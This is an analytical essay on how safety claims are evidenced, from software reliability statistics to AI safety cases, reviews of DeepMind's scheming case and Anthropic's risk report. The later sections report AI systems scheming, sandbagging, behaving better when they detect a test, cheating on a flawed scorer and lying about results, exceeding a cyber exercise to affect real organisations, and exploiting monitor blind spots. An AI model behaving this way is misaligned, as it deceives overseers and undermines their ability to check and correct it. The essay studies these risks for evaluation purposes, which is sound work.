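Arguments and tests can also strengthen each other. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) distinguishes two positions in debates about critical software: a "statistical" one, which requires evidence from realistic testing or use, and a "perfectionist" one, which requires convincing signs that the software has no faults. Regulators have often had to lean towards the second. *Design for validation* reports that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Regulators instead check that developers have followed good practice. The current rules contain 71 objectives for the most critical software, but meeting them all does not directly show how often the software will fail.

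*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies experts who make a claim about a system's failures without being certain of it. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If she assumes the worst about the other 1 per cent, that the system always fails, then the chance of failure on the next use is about 1 per cent. But a system that always fails would fail its first test, so even a few successful tests rule out this case and let her claim a much lower chance of failure.

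Conservative Bayesian inference develops this idea. The engineer states only the beliefs she can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then considers every set of prior probabilities consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply it to aircraft. Let f be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have some. The chance that it survives n flights is

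f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the flights add up, but the first doesn't, because software without faults never fails. After r successful test flights, Bayes's rule gives the chance of surviving n more as

[f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^r].

The engineer doesn't know q, so she uses the value that makes this chance as low as possible. Frequent failures would probably have appeared in the tests, and very rare ones will probably not appear in the next n flights, so the worst value is in between. If she is 90 per cent sure that there are no faults, has seen 1,000 successful flights and wants to predict the next 1,000, the worst value is about one failure in 1,400 flights. The table compares her predictions with those of someone who has seen the same tests but has no prior belief.

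| Further flights | Chance of no failure, without prior belief | Chance of no failure, if 90% sure there are no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| 10,000 | 9% | at least 92.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | at least 90.1% |

Without the tests, the engineer could have guaranteed only 90 per cent. The tests add a lot to her confidence in the next 1,000 flights but very little to her confidence in the next million, which depends almost entirely on her belief in the design.

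Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation regulators can reasonably certify software after perhaps 1,000 test flights, although aircraft of one type may eventually make hundreds of millions. The A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they have more evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. This account is sensible, but it means that passengers take part in the test. It also works only where society can survive an early failure, such as an air crash, so it doesn't apply to a failure that would destroy the Earth.

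Someone must also justify the 90 per cent figure. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 similar systems would ever fail because of a given kind of fault, or counting how many such systems have run for years without such a failure. Both methods turn belief in one design into a prediction about a group of designs, which people can partly check. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a 2011 article that the industry had not collected even basic evidence, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

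A strong belief that a trained network is perfect is particularly hard to justify, because nobody designed its individual parts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore recommends adding a separate, simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The car's safety would then depend less on a network that nobody can verify.

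Conservative methods can also show how much old tests add to confidence in new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which engineers begin 80 per cent confident that a self-driving car is safe enough, and give a 90 per cent probability to an assumption linking its performance in the old conditions to its performance in the new ones. After 200 successful tests in the new conditions, their worst-case confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 successful tests from the old conditions raises it to only 89.9 per cent, and further old tests add almost nothing, because doubt about whether the old results carry over limits what they can contribute.

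Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that attempts to use data conservatively can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions when the data omit important details. They consider a monitor that decides when a car should intervene to avoid danger. A log might record that the monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, but not whether those mistakes were needless interventions or missed dangers.

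### Two arguments with the same weakness

Engineers often support a safety claim with two separate arguments, such as a long test and a mathematical proof, and call this a multi-legged argument. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, one argument for the shutdown software rested on the quality of the design process and the other on examination of the finished product. The regulators were still not confident enough to accept that the software's failure rate was below one in 10,000 demands, but they accepted one in 1,000.

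Bloomfield and Littlewood show how the benefit of a second argument depends on what the two have in common. Suppose each argument leaves 10 per cent doubt about the claim even if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its assumptions are false. To be cautious, treat the claim as false if no argument has true assumptions, and treat two good arguments as no better than one. With one argument, the doubt is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so confidence in the claim is 81 per cent. With two, the doubt is

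0.1 × (1 − r) + r,

where r is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If they are independent, r is 1 per cent and confidence rises to 89.1 per cent. If r is 5 per cent, confidence is 85.5 per cent. If both arguments depend on exactly the same assumptions, r is 10 per cent and confidence stays at 81 per cent, so the second argument adds nothing.

Some overlap is likely in practice. If engineers discover that their tests were unlike real use, they should wonder whether they also misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, which would undermine the proof as well. Using different people doesn't always solve the problem. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists had been overconfident about their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, despite checking one another's work.

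According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a way to calculate confidence in a safety case, but they say that the absolute figures it gives for high-level claims mean little. The figures are more useful for comparing arguments.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of a test and a proof. The test depends on the oracle, which might miss failures, and the proof depends on the specification, the written description of what the software should do. In one example, the test and the proof each left 12 per cent doubt about the claim when used alone, and 4.5 per cent when used together.

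But Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which favourable evidence made the claim less credible. In one, an engineer is 99.6 per cent sure that some software fails less than once in a thousand uses. After it passes 17,921 tests without a failure, her confidence falls to 66.8 per cent.

She has reasoned correctly from her beliefs, although the result looks absurd. She had expected the software to fail about once in 2,500 uses. That rate would satisfy the claim, but it should have produced about seven failures in the tests. Because she saw none, she suspects that the oracle is missing failures, and her probability that it is defective rises from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. She also believes that a defective oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and that software written to a wrong specification is probably very unreliable.

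A successful proof can also lower confidence. In another example, 10,006 successful tests raise confidence from 80 per cent to 99.96 per cent, but adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7 per cent. The engineer thinks that software with a correct specification has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing the proof, because software is rarely perfect. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that software with a wrong specification would always pass, so the successful proof makes her doubt the specification.

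Littlewood and Wright chose the numbers in these examples to produce surprising results, and they leave open whether real experts hold such beliefs. Some of the numbers look odd. But an engineer with a suspiciously perfect test record can at least plant known errors in the software and see whether the oracle detects them.

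## What do AI safety cases rest on?

A safety case combines test records with arguments about the design to convince other people that a system is safe. Nuclear companies write them, as Posiva did for its repository. Some AI developers now write safety cases too, or reports that serve much the same purpose.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this AI system will not sabotage its developer's research". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. Writers usually split the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

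Suppose a developer claims that a system will not sabotage research because it could not do so unnoticed. As evidence, the developer reports that the system tried to hide its actions in 100 tests and a monitor caught it every time. The developer argues from this evidence that the system would be just as bad at hiding in ordinary work. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument. The monitor might raise the alarm whatever a system does, in which case the results would not show that this system is bad at hiding. Hiding might be harder in the tests than in ordinary work, which would break the argument even though the results are genuine. Or somebody might discover that the system has already altered an experiment, which would refute the claim.

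According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers, health services and the people responsible for high-rise buildings adopted them later. AI researchers followed in 2024, on the grounds that industries where failures kill people already used them.

Feakins and colleagues think the AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they scrap the system, so the case can change what they build. The AI researchers mostly use safety cases to assess whether a finished system is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made over many years, and bird-strike testing is only one of the later checks. Safety engineers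 use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a finished product.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should spend their time collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

AI developers cannot fairly cite the success of safety cases in nuclear power while leaving out the methods that may have produced it. But some of those methods are hard to copy. Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft engineers specify what a system will do before they build it, whereas AI developers train a network and then find out what it can do. A company that builds a product on somebody else's AI system may find that the system has changed without notice. AI developers make choices that affect safety, such as what to leave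 out of the training data, and they could record their reasons. But their explanations of how those choices produce safe behaviour are seldom as good as an engine designer's explanation of why a blade will not break, so their safety cases depend more heavily on tests.

### What would a scheming system need?

Google DeepMind published one of the clearest safety cases in 2025, for its AI system Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case is about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its aims were bad, and did not try to show that they were good.

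The argument combines a theory that explains how harm would come about with a record of test results. According to the theory, a scheming system could cause severe harm only if it were as good as the most skilled people at acting unnoticed and had situational awareness, meaning that it understood what it was and what situation it was in. DeepMind tested Gemini on tasks that call for these abilities and concluded that it did not have both.

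The case needs both parts. Severe harm from scheming could happen only if the theory is wrong or Gemini has both abilities, so

P(severe harm) ≤ P(theory is wrong) + P(Gemini has both abilities).

If a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and a 1 per cent chance that Gemini has both abilities, the limit is 11 per cent. If greater confidence in the tests cut the second figure to 0.1 per cent, the limit would fall only to 10.1 per cent.

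Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They tried to show that Gemini was unsafe, because people who write their own safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it.

Two of the reviewers judged in words how strongly the test results favoured each claim, using the idea behind the likelihood ratio. They found moderate support for the narrow claims, that Gemini did not reliably show the tested abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that matter to a decision, that Gemini lacked the abilities it would need to cause harm in use. They gave no figures, because any likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found that the exercise made them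 look at the evidence from several sides, but that the verdicts were not directly useful.

They had several reasons to doubt that the results would carry over. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and the tests of stealth were less independent of one another than their number suggested. The system people would use might also have tools or accumulated information that the tested version lacked.

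The theory fared worse in the review. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to cause it. DeepMind labelled its support for this claim as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, in which DeepMind said that companies' oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them.

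They then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change that nobody at the company had hidden got past the ordinary checks and caused the damage.

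CrowdStrike's update clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that sum. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's safety case is about scheming, but if a careless change can get past the checks, a malicious change that looks careless probably can too. Stealth may matter more for a plan that takes months, because the system would have to go unnoticed the whole time. The theory therefore seems plausible for some routes to harm and wrong for others.

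DeepMind's comparison with employees has other weaknesses. An AI system can work much faster than a person and produce more than people can check, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. The people checking it may also get tired or come to trust it too much.

Even a sound version of this case would not last long. It relies on AI systems lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to give them because it makes them more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what observation would make the case invalid. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and thought the gaps were typical of the field.

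### Anthropic's four arguments

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long *Risk Report* covering several of its AI systems, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that it used only internally and called Model 2. The part about misalignment has the structure of a safety case, with eight numbered claims. One of them is that the systems are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would affect their behaviour in a wide range of situations. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments:

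| Argument from | Anthropic's verdict on such misalignment | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | Unlikely | Predictive record |
| Deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely | Record of experiments, plus an explanation |
| How these systems were trained | Somewhat unlikely | Explanatory plausibility |
| Alignment tests | Unlikely | Predictive record |

The argument from earlier systems is an extrapolation. Anthropic had not found severe pervasive misalignment in its older systems, and it trained the new ones in similar ways. But the new systems are more capable, and one limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as systems grow.

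In the adversarial experiments, researchers deliberately trained AI systems to be misaligned. The resulting misbehaviour was easy to spot, so Anthropic thinks it would notice something similar in Mythos 5. Like the corrosion tests on Yucca Mountain's canister alloy, these experiments create the feared condition on a small scale. They are a good guide only if accidental misalignment would look like misalignment that was trained in deliberately. Anthropic said that a recent hacking incident had made it less confident in this argument.

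The argument from training is that nothing in the process seems likely to produce a system that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. This is a judgement about mechanisms, and no test score can settle it. Bengio and colleagues similarly assume that training does not happen to favour dangerous predictors. Both arguments are weak in the same way, because nobody knows everything that training rewards.

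Anthropic's overall verdict is stronger than any of its four arguments, but some of those arguments depend on another of its claims, that the systems are unlikely to be good at evading the company's oversight. If that claim is false, we would expect even a misaligned system to have a clean history and clean test results, so the four arguments may reinforce one another less than they seem to.

Suppose someone begins by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is severely misaligned. A misaligned system that cannot hide would have a one-in-ten chance of producing a clean history, and the same chance of producing clean tests. If these are independent, seeing both lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.25 per cent. Now suppose a misaligned system has a 10 per cent chance of being able to hide from everything. Its chance of looking clean both times is then

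0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

and the chance of misalignment falls only to about 2.7 per cent, more than ten times as high. Further clean results of the same kind could barely lower it.

Anthropic also argues that a system trying to cause harm inside the company would probably have to try more than once, so the company's monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. If monitors have a 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt, they have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts. This calculation holds only if the monitors' misses are independent, but a system that knew what the monitors overlook could exploit the same gap every time. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.

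### What outsiders found

On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of an incident with Mythos 5. Testers had asked the system to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They left its internet access on, as was normal for them at the time, and switched off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

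Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of those runs when it published its risk report. It did raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. In September, after studying such incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

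The incidents count against the alignment tests that support the claim about unknown pervasive misalignment, because those tests could have predicted serious misbehaviour but did not. The incidents do not refute the claim itself, because a model can behave badly in one kind of situation without behaving badly in most.

METR, the AI evaluation group, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. It redacted nothing, and they made minor changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can check whether an argument is coherent,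 but they have to trust the company about the evidence.

METR had much better access for its next review, which covered a different part of the report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic shared extensive private data, though it could still redact non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the systems Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those systems could plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer can therefore accept a developer's main conclusion and still doubt its judgement about a threshold meant to trigger more caution.

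### When the system knows it is a test

The argument from alignment tests assumes that AI systems behave in tests as they do in use. This assumption may fail if a system can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests because their software could detect when they were being tested.

Suppose a system misbehaves at a rate p when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, a run of n tests without misbehaviour limits p, with 95 per cent confidence, only to about

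3 / [n(1 − a)].

If a system passes 3,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in a thousand. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, only 300 count, and the limit rises to one in a hundred. If it recognises every test, no number of tests can set a limit or show how it behaves in use.

Anthropic tries to measure how awareness of being tested affects a system's choices by examining its internal activity during tests. An AI judge scores each test from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that this awareness seems to have affected at least one choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of tests, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent systems.

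That figure cannot simply replace a in the formula. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A system might behave better because it wants to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Anthropic's guidance allows its systems to say that they suspect a test but asks them to behave the same either way. Evaluation awareness would be harmless if they did behave the same, but researchers have to measure behaviour to find out whether they do.

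A small experiment did so with Fable 5.2, the general-use version of the same system. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Testing Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating on this task about fivefold.

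The experiment took a couple of days, this comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The extra line may also have hinted at what the testers wanted, not only that they were watching. But another observation supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat on most of peralice's other traps, and peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, though, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws and lied about some of its solutions, describing numbers that differed from those in its code.

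Tests can still provide evidence of bad behaviour despite evaluation awareness. AISI discovered Mythos 5's misbehaviour during a test, for example. But good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence as systems get better at recognising tests.

### Practising for the exam

Developers can make test results misleading even if the AI system does nothing to distort them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes an example with older Claude models, which were tested on how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training the models directly on similar dilemmas improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits.

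This is the kind of accommodation that worried the predictivists. Once developers have trained a system on cases like those in a test, a good score shows that the training changed the system's behaviour in such cases, but gives little evidence about how it will behave in others.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a system to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Giving advice is quite unlike being in the dilemma, so these results are much better evidence that the system had learned something general, though they are still far from showing how a more capable system would behave with real power.

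After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added new tests to its audits, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the system cannot solve without breaking the rules. This is a sensible addition, but if the company also trains its systems on similar exercises, passing the test will be weaker evidence that they would stay within the rules elsewhere. Anthropic says it is still difficult to find the most worrying behaviour before release.

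### Publishing the evidence

Some AI developers have committed to safety cases more firmly than others. In OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, they were an aspiration. By November the company had introduced them, along with reviews before an AI system moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and again before release.

Ajeya Cotra argued in September that companies should publish the evidence for their safety claims before anyone works out how to verify it. There is a good case for that order, because outsiders cannot check evidence they do not know exists, and the people who reviewed DeepMind's argument found serious problems using little more than published documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

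Even when a company publishes its safety case, readers depend on what it chooses to include, like the people who received letters from Hossenfelder's share tipster. Someone therefore has to check the case at some point, even if only reviewers who can see the private data.

### Does the person deciding understand the case?

A company can publish a good safety case and its directors can approve it without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is becoming more likely. In the past, a good safety case was a sign that the people who wrote it understood the system. Now developers are in a hurry, and AI systems can produce documents that look coherent even if no person understands them.

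Their method begins by describing the decision, the way people have framed it, the AI system in its surroundings, and the justification for thinking it safe. The organisation then has to show that this description is good enough by checking that the argument is coherent, that facts support it, and that it agrees with outside sources or that any disagreement can be explained. It also looks for what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are false but true enough for the purpose, such as treating gas molecules as points with no size. An AI safety case might assume that a company's staff always follow its procedures, and someone would have to judge whether that is true enough.

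Finally, the decision-maker writes a short safety case about herself, whose main claim is that she understands enough to decide. She must show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters. An examiner might ask her to predict how much of the argument would still hold if the company's monitors missed one incident in ten.

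This requires both explanation and prediction, but from a person instead of a model. It also guards against the illusion of explanatory depth, because she has to use her understanding, not just report that she has it.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people. The company wants an AI system to write some of the robots' code but is worried about scheming. The team started from DeepMind's safety case, and applying the method changed the decision, the design and the safety argument. For example, the team could no longer reuse DeepMind's assumptions about human oversight. It also had to consider what would happen if the company found a problem after shipping products that contained the code.

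They used *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a harder test, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much more uncertain than the robot company's and has much more depending on it. They concluded that the method could still be applied, because even the most speculative argument contains simplifications that people can examine and has to connect with facts somewhere. The robot company can make that connection by measuring its own system, but an argument about superintelligence has to rest on theory, so people then have to ask what supports the theory. The team also suggested that knowing we can't understand a very advanced AI system might itself be useful.

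The trial suggests a fairer way to argue with Yudkowsky and Soares than asking for a forecasting record, since a critic can ask which of their simplifications are true enough and which observations support them. It does not show whether they are right. The method's main weakness is that nobody has tried its tests on a real decision-maker. The team devised the tests by playing the roles themselves, so it is not yet known whether people who passed would make better decisions.

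### Evidence that something is absent

Navaie is more concerned with the research that safety cases cite. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and one good demonstration may be enough. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when circumstances change or people try to make it, which he calls an evidence-of-absence problem. This is especially hard when the system might hide its behaviour, because it could then pass a test by deceiving the testers.

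Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, that journals, funders and laboratories could use to score safety research. He wants to make safety claims easier to inspect and dispute. He does not claim that following the code would show any AI system to be safe, because people can use such systems in more ways than any set of tests can cover. He compares this with medicine, where trials cannot include every kind of patient but rules about evidence have still made claims about treatments more reliable.

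In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed the limits of their results in some detail. Four reported how systems behaved in the worst case or under attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample was tiny and he classified the papers himself, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28 per cent. The contrast is unsurprising because authors can admit a limitation in a paragraph, while reviewing DeepMind's safety case took other people about four months of work.
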